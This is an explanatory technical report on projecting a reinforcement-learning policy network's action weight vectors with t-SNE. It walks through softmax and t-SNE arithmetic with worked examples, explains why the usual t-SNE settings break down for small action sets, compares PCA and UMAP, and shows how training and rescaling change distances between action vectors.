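# Reading a policy network's weights with t-SNE: what projections of learned action representations show

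## What is a policy network, and which of its weights describe actions?

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation to collect as much reward as possible. Its rule for choosing actions is called a policy. A policy network is a neural network that takes a description of the current situation, the state, and returns a probability for each available action. Training sets the network's weights, and in many policy networks these include a separate list of numbers, or vector, for every action. Researchers can then map the actions in two dimensions according to how similar their vectors are, usually with t-SNE, a projection method designed to keep each point's near neighbours close to it. The map is meant to show whether the network has learned similar vectors for actions that a person would call related. Readers easily confuse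 these maps with an older and much more common kind, which shows the network's activity while it runs.

### From a state to a choice

Imagine a cart that drives through a warehouse and has four actions: steer left, steer hard left, steer right and brake. The state is a set of sensor readings. The first layers of the network turn these readings into a shorter list of numbers, the hidden features, written h(s). Suppose there are only two. The first is large when the goal lies to the left, the second when something blocks the way. (Features in a real network seldom have such tidy meanings.) The last layer then computes a score for each action a, called its logit:

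z_a(s) = w_a · h(s) + b_a

Here w_a is the action vector, which holds one weight per hidden feature. The dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and b_a, the bias, is a fixed head start or handicap. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

π(a|s) = exp(z_a(s)) / Σ_k exp(z_k(s)), where k runs over all the actions.

With some invented weights, the cart's network gives these results in two different states:

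| Action | w_a | b_a | Goal to the left, h(s) = (2, 0.5) | Way blocked, h(s) = (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer left | (1.0, 0.0) | 0 | logit 2.0, probability 50.7% | logit 0.0, probability 4.1% |
| Steer hard left | (0.8, 0.4) | 0 | logit 1.8, probability 41.5% | logit 0.8, probability 9.2% |
| Steer right | (−1.0, 0.0) | 0 | logit −2.0, probability 0.9% | logit 0.0, probability 4.1% |
| Brake | (0.0, 2.0) | −1 | logit 0.0, probability 6.9% | logit 3.0, probability 82.6% |

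The four action vectors stack to form the output weight matrix, which has one row per action and one column per hidden feature. The rows for the two left turns are nearly the same, while the row for steering right points in the opposite direction from the row for steering left. Readers can see these relationships directly in a matrix this small, but they need a projection when each action has 512 features.

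The hidden features change between the two states, and so do the logits and probabilities computed from them. These are activations, the values that the network's units take when it processes a particular input. The action vectors and biases are weights, which do not depend on the input.

The weights are stored in the trained network's file, so anyone with the file can plot them. The network produces activations only when someone feeds it a state, so a map of activations requires a collection of recorded states, and the choice of states affects the map.

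### The usual map shows activations

Most published t-SNE plots of trained agents show activations. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, the 2015 *Nature* paper on Atari play, included one, and *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018) described such plots as common in the field.

The most detailed early study, *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016), examined agents that play the Atari games Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. These agents used deep Q-networks, which are not strictly policy networks because they output an estimate of the future reward from each action rather than a probability. There is no softmax, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from an occasional random move. The method still carries over because the layout is similar enough: a Q-network of this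 type also has a last hidden layer and a row of output weights for each action.

Zahavy and colleagues let a trained agent play and recorded the 512 activations in its last hidden layer for each of 120,000 game states. They reduced the 512 dimensions to 50 with principal component analysis (PCA), a linear method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and then used a fast approximate version of t-SNE to reduce those 50 dimensions to two. Each point on the resulting map is one game state. To find out what the clusters contained, they coloured the points by quantities such as the ball's position, the oxygen left in the submarine or the network's value estimate.

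In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, three clusters contained the states in which the agent was digging a tunnel through the left side of the wall, and others contained the states after the tunnel opened. One cluster came from an emulator bug that let the ball pass through an unfinished tunnel. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the map divided mainly by oxygen level and by whether the agent had picked up a diver.

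In *Visualizing Dynamics*, Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor (2016) called reading such a map by hand tedious and said that it needs an experienced eye, so they used a clustering algorithm to group the points. Zahavy and colleagues also used automatic clusters to build a simplified model of the agent's play, and compared their chosen model with 10,000 models built on random clusters. None of the random models scored better. This is decent evidence that the clusters capture something about how play unfolds. It does not establish that the map was faithful to the original 512 numbers, because the clustering used the t-SNE coordinates, together with the value estimate.

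The points on an activation map are states, which is a more basic drawback for a reader interested in actions. An action appears only as a colour on the states where the agent took it. The Seaquest agent never entered the lowest third of the screen, so the map has no points from there. *Visual Diagnostics for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Development* (2018) describes a more extreme case, a deliberately "broken" drone policy that moves only forward and to the right. If that policy's activations are coloured by action, "left" is missing from the map, although the network has an output for it.

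Activation maps can also show structure that was already in the input. *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks* (2021) compared trained policy networks with untrained ones that had random weights. Some networks took full images as input, and others took a compressed code that a separate network had computed from the images. With the compressed code, the untrained network showed about as much structure as the trained one, but this was not true with full images. Probably the compressed code was already structured, and the untrained network preserved some of that structure.

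Researchers still use t-SNE despite these problems. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) applies it to the final hidden layer of a policy network that steers a microrobot, labels each point with one of four ranges of heading, and finds clear groups by label. Some grouping is expected because the network computes its action from exactly these features, so observations that lead to different headings must differ in them. *S2A2* (2026) makes similar plots for several robot manipulation policies, using a middle layer as well as the last one. Outside reinforcement learning, *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026) uses nearly the same method as the Atari study of ten years earlier (PCA to 50 dimensions, then t-SNE) and describes some of its plots as qualitative visualisations, which seems right.

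### What in the weights can become a point

A map of weights uses a different table, which contains no states. The meaning of its points and clusters depends on how one divides the weights.

The most direct choice is to plot one point per action, using the rows of the output matrix as the vectors. Language models give some reason to expect meaning in these rows. A language model also ends in a matrix with one vector per option, in this case per word, which it multiplies by hidden features before applying softmax. Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, tested this matrix with the usual measures of word-vector quality and concluded that it is a valid word embedding, a table of vectors in which related words have related entries. In recurrent language models, it did better than the table of input vectors. The parallel is limited, since a language model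 chooses among thousands of words and learns from vast amounts of text, whereas an Atari agent has at most 18 joystick actions.

There is also a reason within reinforcement learning itself. Suppose that training uses the plain policy gradient, the basic method for adjusting a policy network towards higher reward. On average, a visit to state s then changes the vector of action a in proportion to

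π(a|s) × [q(s,a) − v(s)] × h(s)

where q(s,a) is the reward to expect after taking a in s, and v(s) is the reward to expect from the policy's usual mix of actions there. Two actions that pay off in the same states, and that the policy takes about equally often, receive much the same pushes. As training goes on, the part that their vectors have in common grows, while the random difference they started with stays about as it was. If a cluster of rows is real, then, it should consist of actions to which the network gives similar scores in similar situations (how similar also depends on which features actually occur).

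Besides the rows of the output matrix, some networks have an embedding table, with one learned vector per action, so that they can take actions as input, such as the action from the previous step. Neighbours in such a table would be actions with similar implications for what comes next. Action vectors can also be learned outside any policy. Act2Vec, the method of *The Natural Language of Actions* (2019), learns a vector for each action from the actions that appear around it in sequences, much as word embeddings are learned from sentences. Its projection of drawing strokes places them in order of direction. A cluster in this kind of projection means that the actions appear in similar contexts in the sequences, but a particular policy network need not choose them in similar contexts.

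This type of map is not available for continuous actions. A network that outputs a steering angle, for example, typically has one row of weights for the angle as a whole and no separate row for "30 degrees left".

A second way to divide the weights gives one point per hidden unit. Each unit has a column in the output matrix, which lists how strongly the unit raises or lowers each action's score. In the warehouse example, the second feature's column is 0, 0.4, 0 and 2, so this unit mainly raises the brake's score. A map can also use the weights leading into each unit, which determine what the unit responds to. Real clusters of outgoing weights would be groups of units that raise the scores of the same actions, while real clusters of incoming weights would be groups that respond to the same patterns. Either could indicate redundancy or a division of labour within the layer. Such a map describes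 actions only indirectly, but it has many more points, with 512 for the last hidden layer of the Atari networks.

Finally, one can join all of a network's weights into a single vector, so that each point on the map represents a whole policy. A last layer with 512 features and 18 actions alone contributes 9,234 numbers, including biases. Such a map needs many networks, either from separate training runs or saved at different stages of one run. If the clusters are real, they consist of networks that training brought to similar weights. Similar weights do not guarantee similar behaviour, and two networks with very different weights can return identical outputs. Still, the map allows comparison between agents, which the ordinary activation plot does not. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that the activation plot relies on the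 internal representation of one agent.

### Why plot weights at all?

Convenience is a major reason to study weights instead of activations. Collecting activations requires a working copy of the environment, hours of play and decisions about which states to keep. Weights can be read as a matrix directly from the network's file. This matters most when the environment is a physical robot, or when somebody else trained the network and published only the trained network.

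The output matrix has a row for every action, including those the policy hardly ever takes. A drone policy that never turns left still has a vector for "left", and a map of its action vectors would include a point for it. This looks like a clear advantage over activations, and it could be important for questions about rare behaviour.

However, the average change to an action's vector under the update rule above contains the factor π(a|s). Once the policy has almost stopped taking an action, that action's vector hardly changes, so it stays roughly where its random starting values and early training left it. If "left" were such an action, the map would still show its point in the same size and colour as the others, but the point's position might mean very little.

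A map of 18 labelled actions also takes only seconds to read, and it needs none of the hand-made colourings that the Atari maps required. If "steer left" lands beside "steer hard left", the viewer immediately has an interpretation. But the same viewer would probably have found an explanation for some other arrangement too, and the picture doesn't show how much of the arrangement comes from the network and how much from the projection or chance.

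## How does t-SNE turn weight vectors into a map?

t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, works in two stages. It first converts the distances between action vectors into a table of probabilities that records which actions are neighbours. It then scatters one dot per action on a plane and moves the dots until the distances between them give nearly the same table. The names of the actions play no part in either stage, and whoever draws the plot adds them at the end. The method comes from *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* by van der Maaten and Hinton (2008).

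Six imaginary actions, three ways of steering and three ways of braking, are enough to show the arithmetic. Two action vectors are 1 apart if they belong to the same family (steering or braking) and 3 apart if they don't, so the squared distances are 1 and 9. No flat drawing can reproduce these distances exactly, because they require five dimensions.

### From distances to neighbours

The squared distance between actions i and j adds up the squared differences of their weights over all the hidden features k:

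d²_ij = Σ_k (w_ik − w_jk)²

The program turns these distances into probabilities:

p(j|i) = exp(−d²_ij / 2σ_i²) / Σ_m exp(−d²_im / 2σ_i²), where m runs over all the actions except i

The numerator follows a bell curve (a Gaussian) centred on action i, so it falls quickly as action j gets further away. The denominator makes the probabilities of all i's neighbours add up to one. The bandwidth σ_i is the width of the curve. A narrow curve gives nearly all the probability to the closest actions, and a wide one spreads it more evenly.

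Users do not choose the bandwidth themselves. They choose a perplexity, and the program searches for the bandwidth that produces it, separately for each action. The definition is

Perp(P_i) = 2^H(P_i), with H(P_i) = −Σ_j p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

H is the Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. An even split among three neighbours has a perplexity of 3, and an uneven split among five can have the same value, which is why van der Maaten and Hinton describe perplexity as a smooth count of the effective number of neighbours. They give typical values of 5 to 50.

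Suppose the user asks for a perplexity of 3. Each of the six actions has two family members and three other neighbours, and all six are in the same position, so one search covers them all. Perplexity always rises with bandwidth, so the program can try a value, see whether the result is too low or too high, and keep halving the remaining range:

| Variance σ² | Curve at d² = 1 | Curve at d² = 9 | Probability of each family member | Probability of each other action | Perplexity |
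|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.607 | 0.011 | 0.487 | 0.009 | 2.29 |
| 4.00 | 0.882 | 0.325 | 0.322 | 0.119 | 4.43 |
| 2.00 | 0.779 | 0.105 | 0.416 | 0.056 | 3.37 |
| 1.64 | 0.737 | 0.064 | 0.442 | 0.039 | 3.00 |

In the last row, the curve's values for the five neighbours add up to 2 × 0.737 + 3 × 0.064, or about 1.67. Dividing by this total gives 0.737 / 1.67, or about 0.44, for each family member and 0.064 / 1.67, or about 0.04, for each action from the other family.

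If every weight in the network were ten times smaller, the program's search would find a bandwidth ten times smaller and arrive at the same probabilities. The table of neighbours therefore doesn't record the absolute size of the differences between weight vectors, which is one way t-SNE can show clusters that the weights barely contain.

The two directions of a pair can disagree. An action with unusual weights has to have some nearest neighbour, but that neighbour may have many closer actions of its own. The program averages the two directions and divides by the number of actions n, so that the whole table sums to one:

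p_ij = [p(j|i) + p(i|j)] / 2n

This step also helps fix an outlier's position on the map, because the outlier's p_ij values always sum to more than 1/(2n), however far it lies from the other points. In the example, each pair's similarity is the same in both directions, so p_ij is 0.442 / 6 = 0.0737 for each pair within a family and 0.0064 for each pair across families.

### From neighbours to positions

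The second stage needs a matching table for the dots. If y_i is the position of action i on the plane, the similarity of two dots is

q_ij = (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²)⁻¹ / Σ_{k≠l} (1 + ‖y_k − y_l‖²)⁻¹

This curve is a Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which gives the method the "t" in its name. It falls much more slowly than a Gaussian at large distances. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose it because of what they call the crowding problem. A point in many dimensions can have far more neighbours at a moderate distance than a plane has room for. The older method, SNE, also used a Gaussian on the plane, and the many weak attractions between moderately distant points crushed the points together in the middle of the map.

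Among the six actions, a pair within a family has about 11.5 times the probability of a pair across families. If two steering actions are 1 apart on the map, a braking action must be about 1.9 away to match that ratio with a Gaussian, but about 4.7 away with the t-distribution. The original steering and braking vectors were 3 apart.

The program measures the mismatch between the two tables with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which serves as its loss:

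C = Σ_{i≠j} p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij)

The loss penalises separating close neighbours much more than it penalises placing distant points close together. If a map placed two steering actions so far apart that their q fell to 0.0064, that pair alone would add 0.0737 × ln(11.5), or 0.18, to the loss. If it placed a steering and a braking action so close that their q rose to 0.0737, the term for that pair would be slightly negative (−0.016). The second mistake increases the total loss only because the q values must sum to one, so a higher q for this pair leaves less for the pairs that should be close.

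To lower the loss, the program moves each dot in small steps against the gradient:

∂C/∂y_i = 4 Σ_j (p_ij − q_ij)(y_i − y_j)(1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²)⁻¹

If p_ij is larger than q_ij, the step pulls the two dots together, and if it is smaller, the step pushes them apart. A momentum term carries over part of the previous step to speed things up. (Anyone writing the program from the 2008 paper should know that it prints a plus sign in front of the gradient. The sign must be a minus for the loss to fall, as in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* by Linderman and Steinerberger (2017).)

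At the start, the six dots lie almost on top of one another, so every q_ij is about 1/30, or 0.033. Pairs within a family have a higher p (0.0737) and attract each other, while pairs across families have a lower p (0.0064) and repel each other. The loss starts at 0.51 and can fall to zero only if all three steering actions share one spot, all three braking actions share another, and the two spots are 3.2 apart. A real run may stop a little earlier and leave small gaps, but the best possible t-SNE map of this example shows no distance between actions whose weights differ by a third of the distance between families.

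Early exaggeration also affects where the dots end up. It multiplies every p_ij by a constant during the first steps. Most of the q values are then too small to match, so the strongest attractions dominate and clusters contract into tight groups that can easily move past one another. Linderman and Steinerberger proved that well-separated clusters shrink in this phase. *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (Arora, Hu and Kothari, 2018) added conditions under which the clusters also stay apart, but its proof assumes a large number of points and does not guarantee the result for six or 18. In the six-action example, a factor of 12 raises p for pairs of actions from different families to 0.077, above the starting q of 0.033. All six dots then attract one another, and the families separate only after the program removes the factor.

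The map also depends on the choice of starting positions, because the loss has many local minima and different random starts can end in different maps. Kobak and Berens (2019), in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, found that with a random start the relative position of clusters is almost arbitrary. Starting from the first two principal components preserved the large-scale arrangement better and kept near neighbours together just as well. It also makes the result repeatable.

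Today's default settings reflect some of this experience. The following table compares the settings of the 2008 paper with those in scikit-learn's *TSNE*, the documentation for a widely used Python version:

| Setting | 2008 paper | Current default |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 40 | 30 |
| Early exaggeration | factor 4 for 50 steps | factor 12 for 250 steps |
| Starting positions | random, close to the centre | first two principal components |
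| Learning rate (step size) | 100 at first, then adaptive | automatic, from the number of points |
| Total steps | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A published map should report at least the perplexity and the starting positions, since a reader cannot recover them from the picture.

### Preparing the weights

t-SNE accepts any table of numbers, so someone has to decide what goes into the table. For weights, these decisions can change which actions count as neighbours before the algorithm even begins.

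The first concerns the biases. In the warehouse example, only the brake has a nonzero bias, −1. Adding the bias as a third entry in each vector raises the squared distance between braking and steering left from 5 to 6 and leaves the distance between the two left turns unchanged. This treats the bias as a weight on a feature that always equals 1. That is mathematically correct, but if the real features are usually far from 1 in size, the bias may have too much or too little influence. Since a bias does not depend on the state, it is probably best to leave biases out of a map of which actions suit the same situations and list them separately.

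Centring means subtracting the average action vector from every row. It makes no difference to Euclidean distances, because the same vector disappears from both sides of every comparison. It can make a large difference to cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The table gives the cosine between steering left and each of the cart's other actions:

| Compared with steering left | Squared Euclidean distance | Cosine before centring | Cosine after centring |
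|---|---|---|---|
| Steer hard left | 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Steer right | 4.0 | −1.00 | −0.45 |
| Brake | 5.0 | 0.00 | −0.71 |

Centring the rows changes the opposite of steering left from steering right to braking. The cart still behaves the same, because subtracting one vector from every row shifts all the logits by the same amount, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Cosine distance between uncentred rows therefore depends partly on something that has no effect on the policy, so anyone using cosine distance should centre the rows first.

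Normalising each vector to length one is nearly the same as using cosine distance. For vectors of length one, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, and the bandwidth search cancels the factor of two. Both options discard length, so (0.01, 0.02) and (1, 2) become the same point. This helps when two actions respond to the same features and differ only in strength, but it can mislead when a short vector belongs to an action that the policy stopped choosing early in training and whose weights are still mostly random. Euclidean distance on centred rows is a sensible default, and listing the row lengths beside the map helps readers spot such actions.

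Many guides also recommend PCA before t-SNE. Van der Maaten and Hinton first reduced all their data to 30 dimensions to save time and suppress some noise, and scikit-learn suggests about 50 when the number of features is very high. With few actions this step does nothing useful, because 18 centred vectors occupy at most 17 dimensions, even if each has 512 entries, and reducing them to 30 dimensions leaves the distances between them unchanged. With thousands of actions, PCA discards the directions in which the weights vary least, but small differences in weights can still matter if the matching hidden features take large values.

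### Too few actions for t-SNE

Each of n actions has only n − 1 possible neighbours, so no bandwidth can give a perplexity above n − 1. At that limit, every neighbour has the same probability, so the table no longer distinguishes near from far. In the six-action example, this happens at a perplexity of 5, where each of the five neighbours has a probability of 0.2.

This limit rules out the usual settings for Atari agents. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) explains that the console's joystick has three positions on each axis and one button, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 actions. Farama's *Environments*, part of the current documentation for the same software, lists the same 18 actions, from 0 (do nothing) to 17 (down, left and fire). A perplexity of 30 is impossible for 18 points, and scikit-learn requires a value below the number of points.

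Most Atari networks have even fewer actions because, by default, the software removes those that have no separate effect in a game. In Phoenix, for example, "down-left", "left" and "up-left" have the same effect, and *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) reports a reduced set of 8 actions.

Even at a perplexity of 5, the bottom of the usual range, each point has 5 effective neighbours out of 17, or 29% of the other points. t-SNE normally works with a much smaller share. The maps in the 2008 paper have between 400 and 6,000 points at a perplexity of 40, or roughly 10% to 0.7% of the other points. Kobak and Berens consider even 1% of the number of points a large perplexity, which sacrifices fine detail to pull bigger structures together.

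A simpler solution is to show the distances in a table, shaded from near to far. Eighteen actions have only 153 pairs, so the table can include all of them without any projection. A dendrogram, a tree diagram that joins the closest actions first and then joins groups, makes the groups easier to see. The height of each join shows the distance. For the six actions, the dendrogram would join each family at height 1 and the two families at height 3. These are the true distances, whereas the ideal t-SNE map shows 0 and 3.2.

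Real distances are less regular, so the tree depends on how the distance between two groups is measured (between their closest members, for instance, or as the average over all pairs). *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) points out that clustering methods can arguably distort data even more than two-dimensional maps do, so the distance table is worth printing next to the tree.

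t-SNE becomes reasonable at several hundred actions, when nobody can read the full table any more. Examples are a policy that recommends items from a large catalogue, or one that chooses words from a vocabulary. Maps of hidden units also qualify, with their 512 points for the Atari networks. This threshold is a judgement based on the sizes of successful maps, not a proven minimum. At the upper end, the original algorithm compares every pair of points and becomes impractical much beyond 10,000, though faster approximations can handle more than a million.

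### PCA and UMAP

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), one of the main alternatives to t-SNE, also aims to keep near neighbours together. According to Kobak and Berens, it uses the same attractive forces as t-SNE but different repulsive ones. They compared the two methods on an artificial data set and a set of mouse brain cells, and UMAP scored lower than their carefully tuned t-SNE on both local and large-scale measures. In some cases, UMAP's large-scale layout also depended strongly on the random start. These results don't support the common belief that UMAP is clearly better at preserving large distances. UMAP's setting for the number of neighbours plays the same role as perplexity, so UMAP doesn't solve the problem of small action sets.

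PCA preserves large distances better than small ones, because large distances contribute most to the variance it keeps. Kobak and Berens compared it with t-SNE on an artificial data set of 15,500 points in 15 groups. With standard settings, t-SNE kept 13% of the points' ten nearest neighbours among their ten nearest on the map, while PCA kept about 0%. The rank correlation between original and map distances was higher for PCA, at 0.85 compared with 0.51 for t-SNE.

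PCA has no perplexity setting or random start, and it works with any number of actions. You can also calculate how much of the variance a PCA map contains, which you can't do for t-SNE. For the six actions, the first component separates the two families by 2.9, close to the true distance of 3, and accounts for 86% of the variance. The second accounts for only 3%, the same as three other directions that PCA could equally well have drawn, so vertical positions on that map would mean nothing.

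## What does the distance between two actions' weights say about behaviour?

If two actions have nearly the same vector and nearly the same bias, the policy network gives them nearly the same probability in every state. But two actions can also have similar probabilities in every state the agent visits when their vectors are far apart, so behaviour alone does not determine the distances between weights.

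### From weights to probabilities

The softmax formula divides by the same sum for every action, so the sum cancels when one action's probability is divided by another's. Taking the logarithm leaves the difference between the two logits:

log [π(a|s) / π(b|s)] = (w_a − w_b) · h(s) + b_a − b_b

In the warehouse example, the weights for steering left and steering hard left differ by (0.2, −0.4). When the goal is to the left, h(s) is (2, 0.5), so the log-ratio of the two probabilities is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. Steering left is e^0.2, or 1.22, times as likely as steering hard left, which matches their probabilities of 50.7% and 41.5%.

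A dot product can never exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths (the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality). If R is the greatest length that h(s) reaches in any state, then

|log [π(a|s) / π(b|s)]| ≤ R ‖w_a − w_b‖ + |b_a − b_b|

If ε denotes the right-hand side, the ratio of the two probabilities lies between e^−ε and e^ε, and the probabilities differ by less than ε/2. With ε = 0.1, they differ by less than five percentage points in every state.

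This guarantee is useful only when the vectors are very close. The two left turns are 0.447 apart. In a network with 512 features that each range from −1 to 1, the longest possible feature vector has length √512, or about 22.6. If two actions in that network were also 0.447 apart, the bound would allow one to be about 25,000 times as likely as the other. To guarantee that their probabilities stay within 10% of each other in every state, the vectors would have to be within 0.0042 of each other. Most states will come nowhere near the worst case. A t-SNE map can't show whether two vectors are close enough, because its bandwidth search removes the absolute scale of the distances.

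The guarantee also concerns how often the policy chooses an action, not what the action does. If a policy gave left and right equal probability in every state, their rows could be identical even though the two actions move the cart in opposite directions.

### How training moves the vectors

The log-ratio explains what a small distance means, but not why related actions should end up close. For that one has to look at the training updates. When the agent takes action A in state s, the gradient of log π(A|s) with respect to the vector of action a is

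(1 − π(a|s)) h(s) if A is a, and −π(a|s) h(s) if A is another action

The policy gradient multiplies this by how much better A turned out than the policy's average in that state. Averaging over all the actions the agent might have taken gives the update from the beginning of the report, π(a|s) × [q(s,a) − v(s)] × h(s).

Suppose that both left turns bring a reward of 1 when the goal is to the left, and that the other two actions bring nothing. The average reward v(s) is then 0.922. With a step size of 1, one average update changes the rows as follows:

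| Action | Probability | q − v | Change to the action vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer left | 50.7% | 0.078 | (0.079, 0.020) |
| Steer hard left | 41.5% | 0.078 | (0.065, 0.016) |
| Steer right | 0.9% | −0.922 | (−0.017, −0.004) |
| Brake | 6.9% | −0.922 | (−0.127, −0.032) |

The left turns move in the same direction, and the other two actions move in the opposite direction. The distance between the left turns grows slightly, from 0.447 to 0.451, because steering left is already more likely and so its weights move further. The distance between steering left and braking grows much more, from 2.24 to 2.29. Related actions become neighbours mainly because they move in the same direction while the other actions move away from them.

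The same arithmetic shows how the weights of two interchangeable actions can diverge. Both left turns are equally good here, but each update makes the policy more likely to choose the one it already favours. If this continues for long, the policy may almost stop choosing the other. A map might then separate the two actions, which would correctly reflect how the policy behaves but not how useful the actions are.

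Steering right has the same bad outcome as braking, but its row of weights moves only about a seventh as far because the policy almost never takes that action. The row of a rarely taken action therefore stays near its random starting values, apart from an occasional large jump when the agent tries the action. Since starting values are usually small, several such rows can all remain near the origin and therefore near one another. They would form a cluster on a map of Euclidean distances even if the actions had nothing in common except being rarely taken. A schematic in *Imitate Optimal Policy* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also places less explored weights closer to the origin, but it is not a measurement.

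Weight decay, a common training method that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, removes some of this randomness. If each step shrinks the weights by one part in 100,000, only 37% of the starting vector remains after 100,000 steps. Training keeps applying the shared updates, so the weights of related actions that the policy uses can move closer together. The weights of neglected actions move even closer to the origin.

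The changes in the table add up to zero, apart from rounding, as they do in every average update of this kind. Plain gradient steps therefore never move the average of the rows from its random starting value. This is another reason to centre the rows before using cosine distance, because otherwise the angles depend on that starting value.

### The same policy with different neighbours

Adding the same vector to every row leaves the policy unchanged, and centring the rows cancels this addition. Another change that preserves the policy is harder to deal with. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Dividing a unit's incoming weights and bias by four also divides its output by four, and multiplying its outgoing weights by four then restores every logit exactly. The result is a reparameterisation, a network with different weights but the same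 outputs for every input.

Consider three actions without biases, A = (1, 0), B = (1, 1) and C = (2.5, 0). B is A's nearest neighbour. Now divide the second feature by 4 and multiply its weights by 4:

| | Original network | Rescaled network |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors A, B, C | (1, 0), (1, 1), (2.5, 0) | (1, 0), (1, 4), (2.5, 0) |
| Distance from A to B | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Distance from A to C | 1.5 | 1.5 |
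| Centred cosine of A and B | 0.06 | −0.86 |
| Centred cosine of A and C | −0.61 | 0.54 |
| Features in an example state | (1, 2) | (1, 0.5) |
| Logits of A, B, C in that state | 1, 3, 2.5 | 1, 3, 2.5 |

A's nearest neighbour is now C, under both Euclidean distance and centred cosine. No experiment on the agent's behaviour could distinguish the two networks, in familiar or new states, so we cannot use behaviour to decide which map is right. The problem affects t-SNE, UMAP and PCA alike, because the change is in the table of numbers they take as input.

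Other types of unit allow less freedom. A tanh unit, whose output always lies between −1 and 1, generally can't be rescaled this way. One can reverse the signs of its incoming and outgoing weights, but this doesn't change the distances or angles between actions' weights.

Distances can also be meaningless without any rescaling. If a ReLU unit outputs zero in every state the agent visits, its outgoing weights don't affect the agent's choices in those states, but they still count in full towards the distance between two rows.

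### Measuring distance by behaviour

One way around these problems is to compare the logits instead of the weights. Define the behavioural distance between two actions as the expected square of their logit difference, over the states that the policy visits:

D(a,b) = E_s [(z_a(s) − z_b(s))²]

In the A, B, C example, suppose that both original features have a mean square of 1. The logits of A and B differ by the second feature, so D(A,B) = 1. The logits of A and C differ by 1.5 times the first feature, so D(A,C) = 2.25. After the rescaling, the weight difference between A and B is 4 and the second feature's mean square is 1/16, so D(A,B) is still 4² × 1/16 = 1. Every reparameterisation leaves D unchanged because it leaves the logit differences unchanged.

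It helps to write D in terms of weights. If each action's bias becomes one more entry in its vector, matched by a feature that always equals 1, then

D(a,b) = (w_a − w_b)ᵀ M (w_a − w_b), with M = E_s [h(s) h(s)ᵀ]

M is a table of the average products of all pairs of features. Squared Euclidean distance is the special case in which M is the identity matrix, so all features have the same mean square and the average product of any two different features is zero. Anyone who infers behaviour from distances between weights assumes, usually without noticing, that these two conditions roughly hold.

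It is not true of the cart. The following table compares steering left with the other actions, first when the two example states are equally common and then when the way is blocked nine times out of ten:

| Compared with steering left | Squared Euclidean distance | D, states equally common | D, way usually blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer hard left | 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Steer right | 4.0 | 8.0 | 1.6 |
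| Brake | 5.0 | 6.5 | 8.5 |

Steering hard left is always closest. Whether steering right or braking is next closest depends on where the cart drives, which no map of the weights can show.

Computing D requires activations from recorded states, but these don't have to be the hidden features. The difference between two actions' logits equals the difference between their log-probabilities, so recorded output probabilities are enough.

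D also counts a preference that is the same in every state, whereas variance does not. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) uses a quantity closely related to D, the square root of the variance of the log-ratio between one output and a reference output. For the cart with equally common states, the variance is 4 between left and right and 6.25 between left and brake, while D puts left closer to brake than to right. Variance is probably better for judging whether two actions respond to the same situations, and D is better for judging whether the policy treats them as equals. Both put a lot of weight on rare actions, because a fall in probability from 0.1% to 0.001% changes the log-ratio as much as a fall from 100% to 1%.

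### Does training settle the scale?

One objection to the A, B, C example is that nobody rescales a network after training. Training produces one particular set of weights, and perhaps it favours scales that make distances meaningful.

Weight decay gives this reply some support. It adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Among the rescalings of a ReLU unit that leave the outputs unchanged, the penalty is lowest when the unit's incoming and outgoing weight vectors have the same length. If both lengths are 1 for the second unit in the original network, its share of the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. In the rescaled network the lengths are 1/4 and 4, so its share is 1/16 + 16 ≈ 16.06. Long training with weight decay would push the rescaled network back towards the original, and B would be A's nearest neighbour again.

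Gradient training also restricts a unit's scale even without weight decay. Because rescaling a unit doesn't change the loss, very small gradient steps keep the difference between the squared lengths of its incoming and outgoing weight vectors at its initial value, so the unit cannot drift to an arbitrary scale. Optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight separately, do not preserve this difference.

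Evidence from simpler models supports the same conclusion. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies linear models that recommend items to users by multiplying two learned matrices. If the training penalty applies only to the product of the matrices, each dimension can be rescaled freely, and the cosines between items become arbitrary. In an extreme case, every item has a cosine of zero with every other item, although the recommendations are unchanged. If the penalty applies to each matrix separately, as weight decay does, the solution is unique except for rotations, which change neither cosines nor distances.

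Steck and colleagues simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters. Three rescalings of the same solution produced very different patterns of cosine similarity. The researchers expect deep networks to have similar or larger problems, but their proofs cover only linear models.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) calls the problem "real but circumscribed" and argues that it disappears when a model is trained with vectors of length one. That is reasonable for such models, but the output rows of an ordinary policy network have no fixed length during training, and normalising them afterwards doesn't undo an earlier rescaling. In the example above, the uncentred cosine of A and B is 0.71 before the rescaling and 0.24 after.

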